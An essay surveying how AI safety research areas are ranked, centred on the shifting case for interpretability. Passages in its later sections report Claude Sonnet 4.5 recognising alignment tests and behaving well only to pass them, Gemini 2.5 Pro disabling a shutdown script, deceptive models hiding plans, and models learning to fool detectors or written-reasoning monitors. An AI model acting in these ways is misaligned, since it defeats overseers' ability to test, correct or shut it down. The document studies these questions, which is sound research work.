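He gave agent foundations the highest score for educational value because he thought it was the best area for learning to question mistaken assumptions about safety. His case for interpretability shows how agent foundations can inform other research. He expected interpretability to help developers understand what they had built and help other people hold them responsible for it. But he thought its most important use might be to help rival companies and countries cooperate, since each could see what the other's AI was doing. He based this partly on work in agent foundations, including his own paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. A student could likewise study agent foundations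 for a year before making a career in interpretability.

Critch rated accountability the opposite way. He thought it would help a great deal, but gave it only 3 for educational value because there was so little technical work to learn from.

An advocate who recommends agent foundations as training is therefore making a claim about people's careers. That claim can be true even if the field's theorems never make an AI safer, but it depends on what the students do next. Critch's score also doesn't account for the years students give up to study the field.

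### Research that makes regulation feasible

Several of the higher scores depend on an argument about regulation. Critch thought that computer scientists could help humanity survive mainly by preparing for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. Legislators usually want a rule to look technically achievable before they pass it. Companies can easily dismiss a rule as unreasonable if nobody will know how to comply for ten years, but this is harder once researchers have published a method.

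Suppose the public wants banks to give the true reason whenever an AI refuses someone a loan. If researchers have already shown how to extract such reasons from a model, a law requiring banks to give them is easier to pass, even if the banks end up using a different method. Critch wanted researchers to guess what the public would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start work early. He also warned them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were.

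This theory of impact has several steps, and readers questioned different ones. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that a lack of technology was holding regulation back. Medical regulators already require companies to document how they develop and test their products. The regulators audit those records and can keep a product off the market. Holtman thought governments could treat AI companies the same way without any new research, so he ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did.

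Holtman and Critch disagree about facts. Holtman is right that some useful rules need no new science, but an auditor can't tell from a company's paperwork alone whether a model is hiding something. So Critch's argument is stronger for rules about a model's internals than for rules about how a company behaves.

Daniel Filan accepted that research could make regulation easier but doubted that the regulation would always be good. For example, established companies may shape the rules to keep out competitors. Critch replied that he valued early regulation, such as the European Union's data protection law, mainly because it established that governments could limit what technology companies do. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

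### What Christiano and others disputed

Paul Christiano challenged the lowest scores. One of them was for preference learning, and Critch's first example of that area was a paper Christiano had written with colleagues.

Christiano's first objection concerned robustness. Critch thought that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so robustness research mostly leads them to release it sooner. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, in which case the research would also make the released system more reliable.

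Suppose a company scores its system for reliability and speed. Both scores start at 50 and rise by 10 points a year, and a discovery in the first week adds another 10 points to reliability. If the company releases the system when reliability reaches 75, the discovery brings the release forward from two and a half years to one and a half, and the system is no more reliable at release. If the company waits until the two scores total 150, the release comes only six months earlier, and reliability is 80 instead of 75. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Historians of technology could help settle whether companies behave this way.

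The dispute over alignment was mainly about what kind of catastrophe to expect. Critch thought that progress in aligning AI with its users would generally not help humanity survive, because companies would release powerful systems sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano replied with what he called a standard argument: AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be disastrous if they are much more competent than people, and better alignment methods would let developers prevent this. He couldn't tell which part Critch rejected.

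Critch replied that he considered other problems more likely to destroy humanity than individual systems with the wrong goals. Even if everyone has a powerful AI that serves them faithfully, he argued, the systems may still do terrible harm as they compete. Christiano thought that companies and governments could use aligned AI too, and that AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions needed to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

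Suppose, for illustration, that AI poses a 10% existential risk, all of it from either systems with the wrong goals or obedient systems that do harm together. One project would remove a tenth of the first risk, and another would remove a tenth of the second. Someone who attributes 8 of the 10 percentage points to systems with the wrong goals should expect the first project to reduce the total risk by 0.8 points and the second by 0.2. Someone who attributes 2 points to them should expect the reverse. These two people would rank the projects in opposite orders even though they agree on what fraction of its target risk each project would remove.

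Vanessa Kosoy listed other questions that affect the ranking: whether companies would solve the alignment of individual systems anyway, whether that problem has to be solved before anyone can make progress on aligning AI with society as a whole, and how bad it would be if a small minority controlled aligned AI. Kosoy was not convinced that society-wide alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments.

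Rohin Shah's objection is harder for Critch to dismiss, because Shah accepts his argument about regulation. Shah expected most rules to require a system to have a vaguely defined property, such as fairness. Developers would need ways to train the system to have that property and to make sure it kept the property in new circumstances. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness. Critch gave both areas 1 out of 10.

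Another reader, Raemon, was surprised by what the score of 3 for agent foundations meant. The table doesn't distinguish an area that helps only a little from one that could do both great good and great harm. An area that adds 3 units of safety has the same total as one that adds 9 but removes 6. Yet a researcher who can choose safe projects within the second area should prefer it.

The scale also has no negative numbers. A score of 1 for preference learning could mean that it helps slightly, but Critch's worry about early releases suggests he may have thought it harmful on balance. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether Critch would accept even the claim that the research is worthwhile.

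He predicted that preference learning would take off in the 2020s, and it is now a routine part of training language models. This supports his view that industry would not neglect the work for long, but it doesn't show whether the work has made humanity safer.

Publishing the scores still made the debate more precise, because critics could object to a particular number and ask for the reasoning behind it. Raemon wanted Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky to publish similar assessments, even though they were unlikely to agree.

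### A survey of 53 experts

Asking many people makes a ranking less dependent on one person's opinion. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Each of the 53 who responded chose the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated areas within them.

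The experts rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The second was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

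| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests of abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| 44 | Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
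| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysing the features and circuits inside a model | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Practical work on testing and monitoring AI ranked highest, and theories of machine learning took most of the lowest ranks. The two areas closest to agent foundations, decision theory and embedded agency, ranked in the bottom third. Critch had also given agent foundations a low score for helpfulness, but largely because people could misuse it, and no survey question directly addressed misuse.

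Critch treated interpretability as a single area, whereas O'Brien and colleagues divided it into several, which ranked from 13th to 60th. The later debate over interpretability is partly about which of these to pursue. The survey is no check on Critch's scores for fairness and accountability, because every area in those two categories had too few ratings.

The experts agreed much more about some areas than others. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, and the variance of their answers, averaged over the two questions, was only 0.29. The equivalent figure for the analysis of features and circuits was 2.56. That area's average importance rating was 3.43. Two ratings of 5, three of 4 and two of 1 would produce exactly the average and variance that O'Brien and colleagues report for its importance. A funder who saw only the average would not know that some experts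 probably thought the work hardly mattered.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests one reason experts' ratings might split. The 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and the groups disagreed about how important AI safety is. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. If the experts who rate a research area are divided in this way, their average rating may not match any expert's opinion.

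### How much the ranking can support

The score for promise resembles the formula for a programme's gain in survival, but levels of agreement are not probabilities. Two experts may both strongly agree, one because she thinks an area would remove a tenth of the risk and the other because he thinks it would remove nearly all of it.

The survey also asked about a disaster much smaller than extinction, so research that would prevent an accident with 200 deaths could get the top score for importance even if it did nothing for humanity's survival. A decision theorist who expects her work to matter only for superintelligent AI might give it a low score for preventing the next accident and a high one for preventing extinction. The low ranks of decision theory and embedded agency are therefore weak evidence against claims that these areas matter to existential risk.

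The two-year limit and the $10 million budget also affect the ranking. Experts rated controlling access to AI systems as more important than almost any other area, but it ranked 44th because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues listed such areas separately for funders who can spend more or wait longer.

Another problem is that different people rated different areas, so the experts on weapons tests may simply have been more generous than the experts on decision theory. Respondents also chose categories they knew, so they may have favoured their own subjects. All but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which is less encouraging if many of them were rating their own work.

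The top rankings are also sensitive to individual ratings. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

More recent studies avoid some of these problems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities* and published separate lists of the most important and the most cost-effective areas, a distinction that a single score can hide. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems ranked first for importance, while a collection of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

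Some of the people who produced the lists could profit from them. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclosed all this and gave the disclosure to independent reviewers. The disclosure makes the conflict easier to judge, but outsiders still can't tell how much it affected the lists.

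Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a far larger panel of 272 experts, who could read each other's reasons and revise their answers over three rounds. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. But they ranked 24 risks, not research areas, and a large risk may be a poor subject for research if nobody has a promising way to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues also say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such events happen.

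Nobody has yet compared any of these rankings with what the research went on to achieve, though parts of them could be tested. The last of Critch's forecasts of neglect can be checked in 2030. O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts to name signs of progress in each area, so a funder could give $10 million each to an area near the top and one near the bottom, then look for those signs two years later. Scores for importance are much harder to test because, if no catastrophe happens, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular piece of research prevented one.

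## How has the case for interpretability research changed?

People can at least check whether a research area's methods work as well as its advocates expected. Advocates of interpretability have done this, and several have publicly weakened their claims as a result. Critch rated interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness in 2020. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, then grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours.

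Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network by studying its parts. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting billions of numbers until the network does its job, and nobody knows in advance what each number will be for. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for a concept, and for circuits, in which some features trigger others. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to trigger "Austin".

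### About twenty ways to help

Neel Nanda, who then worked at the AI company Anthropic, listed about twenty arguments that interpretability research would reduce existential risk (*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, 2022). One is that researchers could find out why a model gives bad answers, which would speed up other alignment work. Another is that a company could inspect a finished model for signs of deception, or stop a training run as soon as the model started to go wrong. Rival companies could trust each other more if each could see what the other's systems were doing, and regulators could demand inspections. The list also includes the suggestion that nobody needs a theory of impact, because understanding a mysterious system is bound to help.

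With so many routes, only one has to work. If five routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

But the routes may share an assumption. Suppose they all depend on tools that give an accurate picture of the most advanced models, and researchers have a 20% chance of finding such tools. If each route would then have a 50% chance of working, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are.

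| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Chance that at least one works if they are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

Nanda's actual list lies somewhere between these extremes. Several entries overlap, as he acknowledged, and most require tools that work on advanced models, but some require much less success than others. Nanda thought that detecting deception would be easier than inspecting a model for every kind of fault. The argument that studying models would make people notice how little they understand requires hardly any success.

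A 41% chance that some route works is only a 41% chance that the research helps in some way. That supports the claim that the research is worthwhile, but the research could still raise humanity's chance of survival by only a tiny amount.

A route to impact may also require more steps than it seems to. Rohin Shah, commenting on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, doubted that inspecting a finished model would save anyone. He argued that a safe model would have been safe without the inspection, and that if a company holds back a dangerous one, somebody else will release a similar model. The inspection helps only if it convinces most of the doubters and the resulting delay is long enough to matter. Shah preferred using interpretability tools during training, which requires fewer things to go right. He later added that he had understated the value of inspections, because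 companies may race less if they know a rival examines its models thoroughly.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that a company whose model fails inspection can't assume that its next attempt will be independent of the first. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of being safe and the inspection never makes a mistake. If the attempts are independent, a company that can train three models has a 66% chance of getting a safe one. If any unexplained error in one model would recur in all three, the chance is still 30%.

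Nanda also asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments quickly. The group rated speeding up other alignment research highest, regulation second lowest, and trust between rivals lowest. Those last two uses were a large part of Critch's reason for rating interpretability highly, so people who agreed that the research would help could disagree almost completely about how.

### Segerie's comparison with cheaper methods

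After giving a talk on AI risk and interpretability, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie struggled to answer a question about what the research was for. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) goes through Nanda's list one argument at a time. Its main objection is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, other methods would probably do it better.

| What interpretability might do | What Segerie thought would work better |
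|---|---|
| Predict how future systems will behave | Tests of behaviour, which revealed sudden gains in ability before anyone explained them |
| Inspect a finished model for misalignment | Questioning the model and testing what it does |
| Detect deception | Prompting, deliberate attacks on the model, and monitoring its written reasoning |
| Help rivals cooperate | Governance work and public statements by experts |
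| Teach people what a model has discovered | Studying what the model does, as Go players study Go programs |
| Train models to do the right thing for the right reasons | Training them to reason in small steps that people can check |

These comparisons matter because a route adds nothing if an easier method would have achieved the same result. Suppose five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, but other methods would make each result unnecessary four times out of five. Each route then has only a 2% chance of adding anything, and the chance that at least one does falls from 41% to about 10%.

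Segerie spent longest on deception, which he considered the main motivation for the field. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. He also argued that features aren't dangerous in themselves, since a model with a feature for guns may just be good at recognising guns. Following Hubinger, he noted that a model might have no deceptive thoughts to find. A factory cleaning robot doesn't plan what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may not have planned to seize it, but could still do so when the chance came.

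Objections like these weaken the case much more than refuting a single route does, because they threaten several routes at once. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, losing one lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 41% to 34%.

Segerie also complained that the list counted only interpretability's benefits, not its harms. For example, researchers had already made models run faster with a method very similar to the "logit lens", which reads a model's unfinished prediction partway through its computation. If such harms were large enough, interpretability would not be worthwhile. Segerie still called the work commendable and thought some people should do it. He objected more firmly to the priority it received, since 14 of the 16 final projects on one AI safety course in June 2023 were about interpretability.

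### Four replies

Richard Ngo thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, and asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify the practical use of astronomy. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough to recommend it. Galileo is an example picked from the successes, so he is weak evidence of how often new science proves useful. Ngo also agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field, which concedes part of Segerie's point about priority.

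Shah replied that some of Segerie's objections were too general. Segerie had warned that insights into models can make them more powerful, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to fool it. Both problems affect nearly every method for building aligned AI, so neither is a reason to prefer another method to interpretability. They are better arguments for a long pause in AI development, which Shah suspected was what Segerie really wanted. Shah hoped interpretability would give other safety methods new abilities. For example, two AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments.

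Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to meet a very ambitious goal to be useful. By his standard, the explained part of a model should, on its own, perform as well as an AI trained with 90% of the original computing power. An earlier explanation of how an image network detects curves accounted for about half of what it was meant to explain on the usual measure, but Greenblatt thought it would probably score well below 10% on his. He estimated that even a greatly compressed explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages.

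Abram Demski, who had defended agent foundations against similar doubts, was thinking of doing more interpretability work and gave Segerie a chance to talk him out of it. Segerie mostly failed. Demski saw the unimpressive existing work as a reason to do better work.

### A practical test

By 2024, much of the field was working on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activity by combining a few items at a time from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, will match one concept that people can understand. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models this way. Amodei thinks that even a small model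 may contain a billion or more.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with the dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where Nanda now worked, therefore tested whether the method helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden by jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. The probe learns the weights from labelled examples and doesn't explain the model's activity.

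They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few clear concepts should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, scoring a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones.

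The autoencoder also lost information. A linear probe scored about four or five percentage points lower on unfamiliar prompts when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the model's original activity.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. It had a feature for question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have learned to look for question marks instead of harmful intent. The team corrected the data before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate the autoencoder's usefulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could discover such flaws too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the paper's results as "substantially more negative" than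 those they had posted a few months earlier.

Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though they didn't call the method useless. One failure on harmful intent might only mean that it is a poor concept to test, but they worried that researchers had rarely found tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods.

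A later experiment helps explain why the method had looked so promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the experiment shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. Google DeepMind's researchers had spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstructions.

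### Amodei's race

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more hopeful in April 2025. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power, even in a very advanced model. He bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

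He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He therefore urged scientists to join interpretability research and rival companies to spend more on it. He supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give interpretability research more time.

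Amodei's case is mainly a claim about priority. He called interpretability arguably more important than the constant release of new models, a comparison that leaves out other safety research. Some of his language comes close to calling it essential, but he also wrote that it is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes a good outcome more likely. His plan depends on partial progress being useful. If powerful AI is possible in 2027 and democracies can use a two-year lead to work on interpretability, they would have to finish by 2029, but the earliest date in his bet was 2030. Unless the research goes faster than he bet, people will have to rely on partial tools.

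Anthropic had some evidence that partial tools help. One team gave a model a hidden flaw, and several other teams worked out what it was, some of them with interpretability tools. But Amodei's account doesn't show how many of the teams that used the tools would have succeeded without them.

### Nanda's change of mind

A few weeks later, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Nanda then reread Amodei's essay, realised that it did not explicitly make such a strong claim, and corrected his post. He also stressed that he had once believed the claim himself.

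One argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear but should find it harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda replied that people who argue this way notice the flaws of external tests but overlook equally serious flaws in internal ones. Interpretability tools make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, or even 99.99%, of a model would be enough. Nanda doubted that any existing line of research would produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and suggested defining "highly reliable" roughly as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

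He still wanted interpretability in a portfolio of safeguards. If each safeguard catches 70% of dangerous plans, six together catch 99.9%, if their failures are independent. Interpretability is therefore valuable if it fails in different cases from external tests.

Interpretability was probably not Nanda's first choice, even for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. He thought monitoring a model's written reasoning was an easier way to make progress. One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* warned that the most dangerous systems might reason in a form people can't read. If so, monitoring would work less well, and interpretability could become a higher priority even if it hadn't improved.

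### Pragmatic research

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable version of it in current models, and trying the simplest methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new model in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from that activity as the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

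This is good evidence against Segerie's view that interpretability is nearly always the worse option, because the ordinary tests had failed and work on the model's internals partly repaired them. However, the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. Google DeepMind doesn't count the result as traditional mechanistic interpretability, though it thinks people trained in that field were best placed to achieve it.

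Another of its examples supports Segerie's argument. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team was able to explain and fix this without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

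Google DeepMind explicitly claims that the next interpretability researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on such measurable problems. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. It also argues that researchers who have learned to work with models' internals and test hypotheses about them can now do useful safety work, whether or not the original programme succeeds. That is a good reason for them to change projects, but a weaker reason for a student to learn those skills.

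Ngo objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that people seldom make the most important discoveries by looking for work that will be useful within ten years. He thought that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment. Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk. They disagree partly about whether P(S|not R) is very low when R means a deep theory of intelligence. If it is, small improvements alone are very unlikely to save humanity. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for announcing the change, saying that most people change direction quietly.

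### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, replied that people had exaggerated the death of the ambitious approach. He still aims to understand fully how neural networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves as it does. For example, a model that gives a false answer may be lying or mistaken. The answer could be the same in both cases, but the computation behind it should differ.

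Gao's main evidence came from a different way of training models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular simple task. The circuits that remained were smaller than those in ordinary models, and their parts often matched natural concepts. Gao's team tried to make the network easier to interpret during training, whereas researchers who use sparse autoencoders try to interpret a network that has already been trained.

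The team found that making the weights sparser makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Google DeepMind saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough to use on the most powerful models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and a promising complement to other safety methods. It presents the research as worthwhile and potentially very beneficial, but doesn't suggest that humanity depends on it.

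Some critics doubt that full understanding is possible at all. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want to describe an enormous model in great detail, yet briefly enough for a person to grasp. Gao could answer that nobody needs to hold the whole description in mind, just as no engineer remembers every part of an airliner. But an engineer can usually examine one part in isolation, and researchers would have to show that they can do the same with a neural network.

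*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the pragmatic approach. It warns that if researchers have to beat simple external methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, even if it explains little. It argues that they should commit either to understanding models or to improving the measured results. The danger is real for a young method, which may need years of work before it can compete. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders shows the opposite danger, since its researchers learned little about whether the method was useful until they compared it with other methods.

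The field's growth has also weakened the case for joining it. Suppose it had 10 researchers in 2020 and has 300 now. If returns are logarithmic, an additional researcher now contributes one-thirtieth as much as in 2020, unless the field's prospects have improved. Someone who recommended interpretability to every student in 2020 could reasonably recommend something else today, even if the experiments had not been disappointing.

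## When is a modest defence a rationalisation?

Nanda and his colleagues weakened their claims about interpretability because their tests went badly. Many modest defences are never tested in this way, and critics suspect that some are rationalisations, reasons people find for a choice they made on other grounds. A rationalisation can still be true. Someone who studies decision theory because she loves it may be right that it reduces existential risk, but her saying so is weak evidence, because she would probably have said it even if it were false.

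### A claim that almost anyone can make

One can say that almost any research helps a little, as the 2010 critic did with solid-state physics. An advocate who promises only "some" reduction in risk doesn't have to say how much, and even one chance in a trillion of helping would make the claim true.

An advocate who claims only that her research is worthwhile can best reply that this is harder to establish than to assert, since she must show that the good effects outweigh the bad. This claim is also enough when she asks for little. A professor who studies decision theory in her own evenings doesn't need to compare it with other research. If she asks a funder for $5 million, she should say roughly how large the benefit is and how it compares with other uses of the money. The complaint is therefore fair against advocates who claim only that their research is worthwhile but ask for money and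 recruits that would be justified only if it were a priority.

### Retreating under challenge

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called another manoeuvre the "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle design. People lived in the pleasant bailey and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when attacked. A research institute might tell donors that humanity will die without its work, tell critics that the work may be of some use, and then repeat the original claim to donors.

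To prove this, a critic has to show that the same person or organisation made both claims about the same work and kept benefiting from the stronger one. Someone who permanently gives up the stronger claim, as Nanda did, has changed their mind. Two people in one field who make different claims are disagreeing with each other. The debate over agent foundations looks more like disagreement and confusion than retreat. Rice and Manheim found that its advocates mixed several arguments together, but Dai, for example, made only modest claims, and the contributor who warned against overselling in 2026 was almost certainly not trying to protect anyone's fundraising.

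A field can benefit from retreating from a strong claim to a modest one even when different people make the two claims. A student may join because an institute's leader says that survival depends on the research. When she questions the researchers, they say only that it might help. Nobody has lied to her, but she can't find anyone who will take responsibility for the claim that persuaded her to join. The researchers could prevent this by correcting exaggerated claims that other people make on their behalf.

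### When the favourite subject is also the most important

In 2016, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, described a warning sign he called suspicious convergence. He imagined a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his listener says she cares more about human welfare, the man replies that this is the best way to improve that too. He could be right, but the best thing for one purpose is seldom the best for another, so it is more likely that he makes both arguments because he likes opera.

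Suppose ten researchers each love a different subject, and each decides that hers does the most to reduce existential risk. At least nine of them are wrong. The problem is less serious if each says only that her subject helps, since all ten could be right.

But people may also come to love a subject because they think it is important, so it helps to know whether the enthusiasm or the belief came first. Ngo was sceptical of agent foundations for years before he took it up, so his enthusiasm is less suspicious than that of someone who had always wanted to be a logician.

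An advocate can also admit to mixed motives. Years ago, someone asked Dai why he was going to a MIRI workshop when he had reservations about the institute's plans. He answered that he was human and had conflicting motivations, and was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

### Easy problems and important ones

John Wentworth criticised the whole alignment field in a December 2024 postmortem. He compared its researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, newcomers start with the hard problems, make no progress and move to something they can finish. Finished work brings jobs and grants, he said, so the field fills with people who study what is easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on it. He wanted to recruit people with stronger technical skills, roughly those of a physicist with a doctorate,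 hoping they would keep working on the hard problems.

Choosing an easier problem can be the right choice. A problem that matters ten times as much is still the worse choice if the researcher is a hundred times less likely to solve it. Wentworth's criticism therefore depends on the easier problems mattering very little, or on companies solving them anyway. Shah disagrees that the easier problems matter so little. He thinks much of his team's practical work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can know in advance whether it will.

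Defenders of practical work sometimes compare it to cancer research, which is messy and often fails but has steadily improved treatment. But doctors can run clinical trials to find out which ideas work. Alignment researchers can't yet test theirs on systems more powerful than today's, so useless work may survive much longer.

### When safety research speeds up AI

A more serious criticism than these is that the research does harm. Dai gave faster AI progress as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. A better theory of how to reason and decide could help people make AI safe, but it could also help people who only want to make AI more powerful, and its discoverer can't control who uses it.

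Suppose that companies will build dangerously powerful AI in 10 years, and that alignment researchers need 12 years to prepare for it. The researchers will be two years late. Now someone makes a discovery that saves the researchers one year and the companies three. The AI will arrive in 7 years and the researchers will need 11, so they will be four years late. The discovery helped with alignment, but it made humanity less safe.

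That is enough to defeat the worthwhile claim, because whether research is worthwhile depends on its harms as well as its benefits. The merit claim is unaffected, because the discovery may still be brilliant. Even the essential claim could be true, since humanity might eventually need the theory but be better off without it for now.

Researchers often reply that someone else would have made the discovery soon. If so, their work did little harm but also little good. One reader of Ngo's posts called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of one's work while treating the bad ones as inevitable. Companies also have strong reasons to make AI more useful, so a charity that pays for safety research with that effect may just be saving them money.

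A better reply is that some research helps safety far more than it helps developers. Researchers can also keep dangerous results to themselves, as MIRI did when it stopped publishing its work by default. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the work.

Besides speed, another possible harm is misuse. In the 2026 paper *Position*, Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for preventing harmful output can also help a government or company censor information and manipulate people. Improving these methods therefore also improves the tools available for censorship.

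### Ngo's case against his own field

Richard Ngo made the most detailed version of these charges in two posts in August 2026. He worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, largely because of its prestige. He includes his past self among the people he criticises. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities but instead did a lot to advance capabilities.

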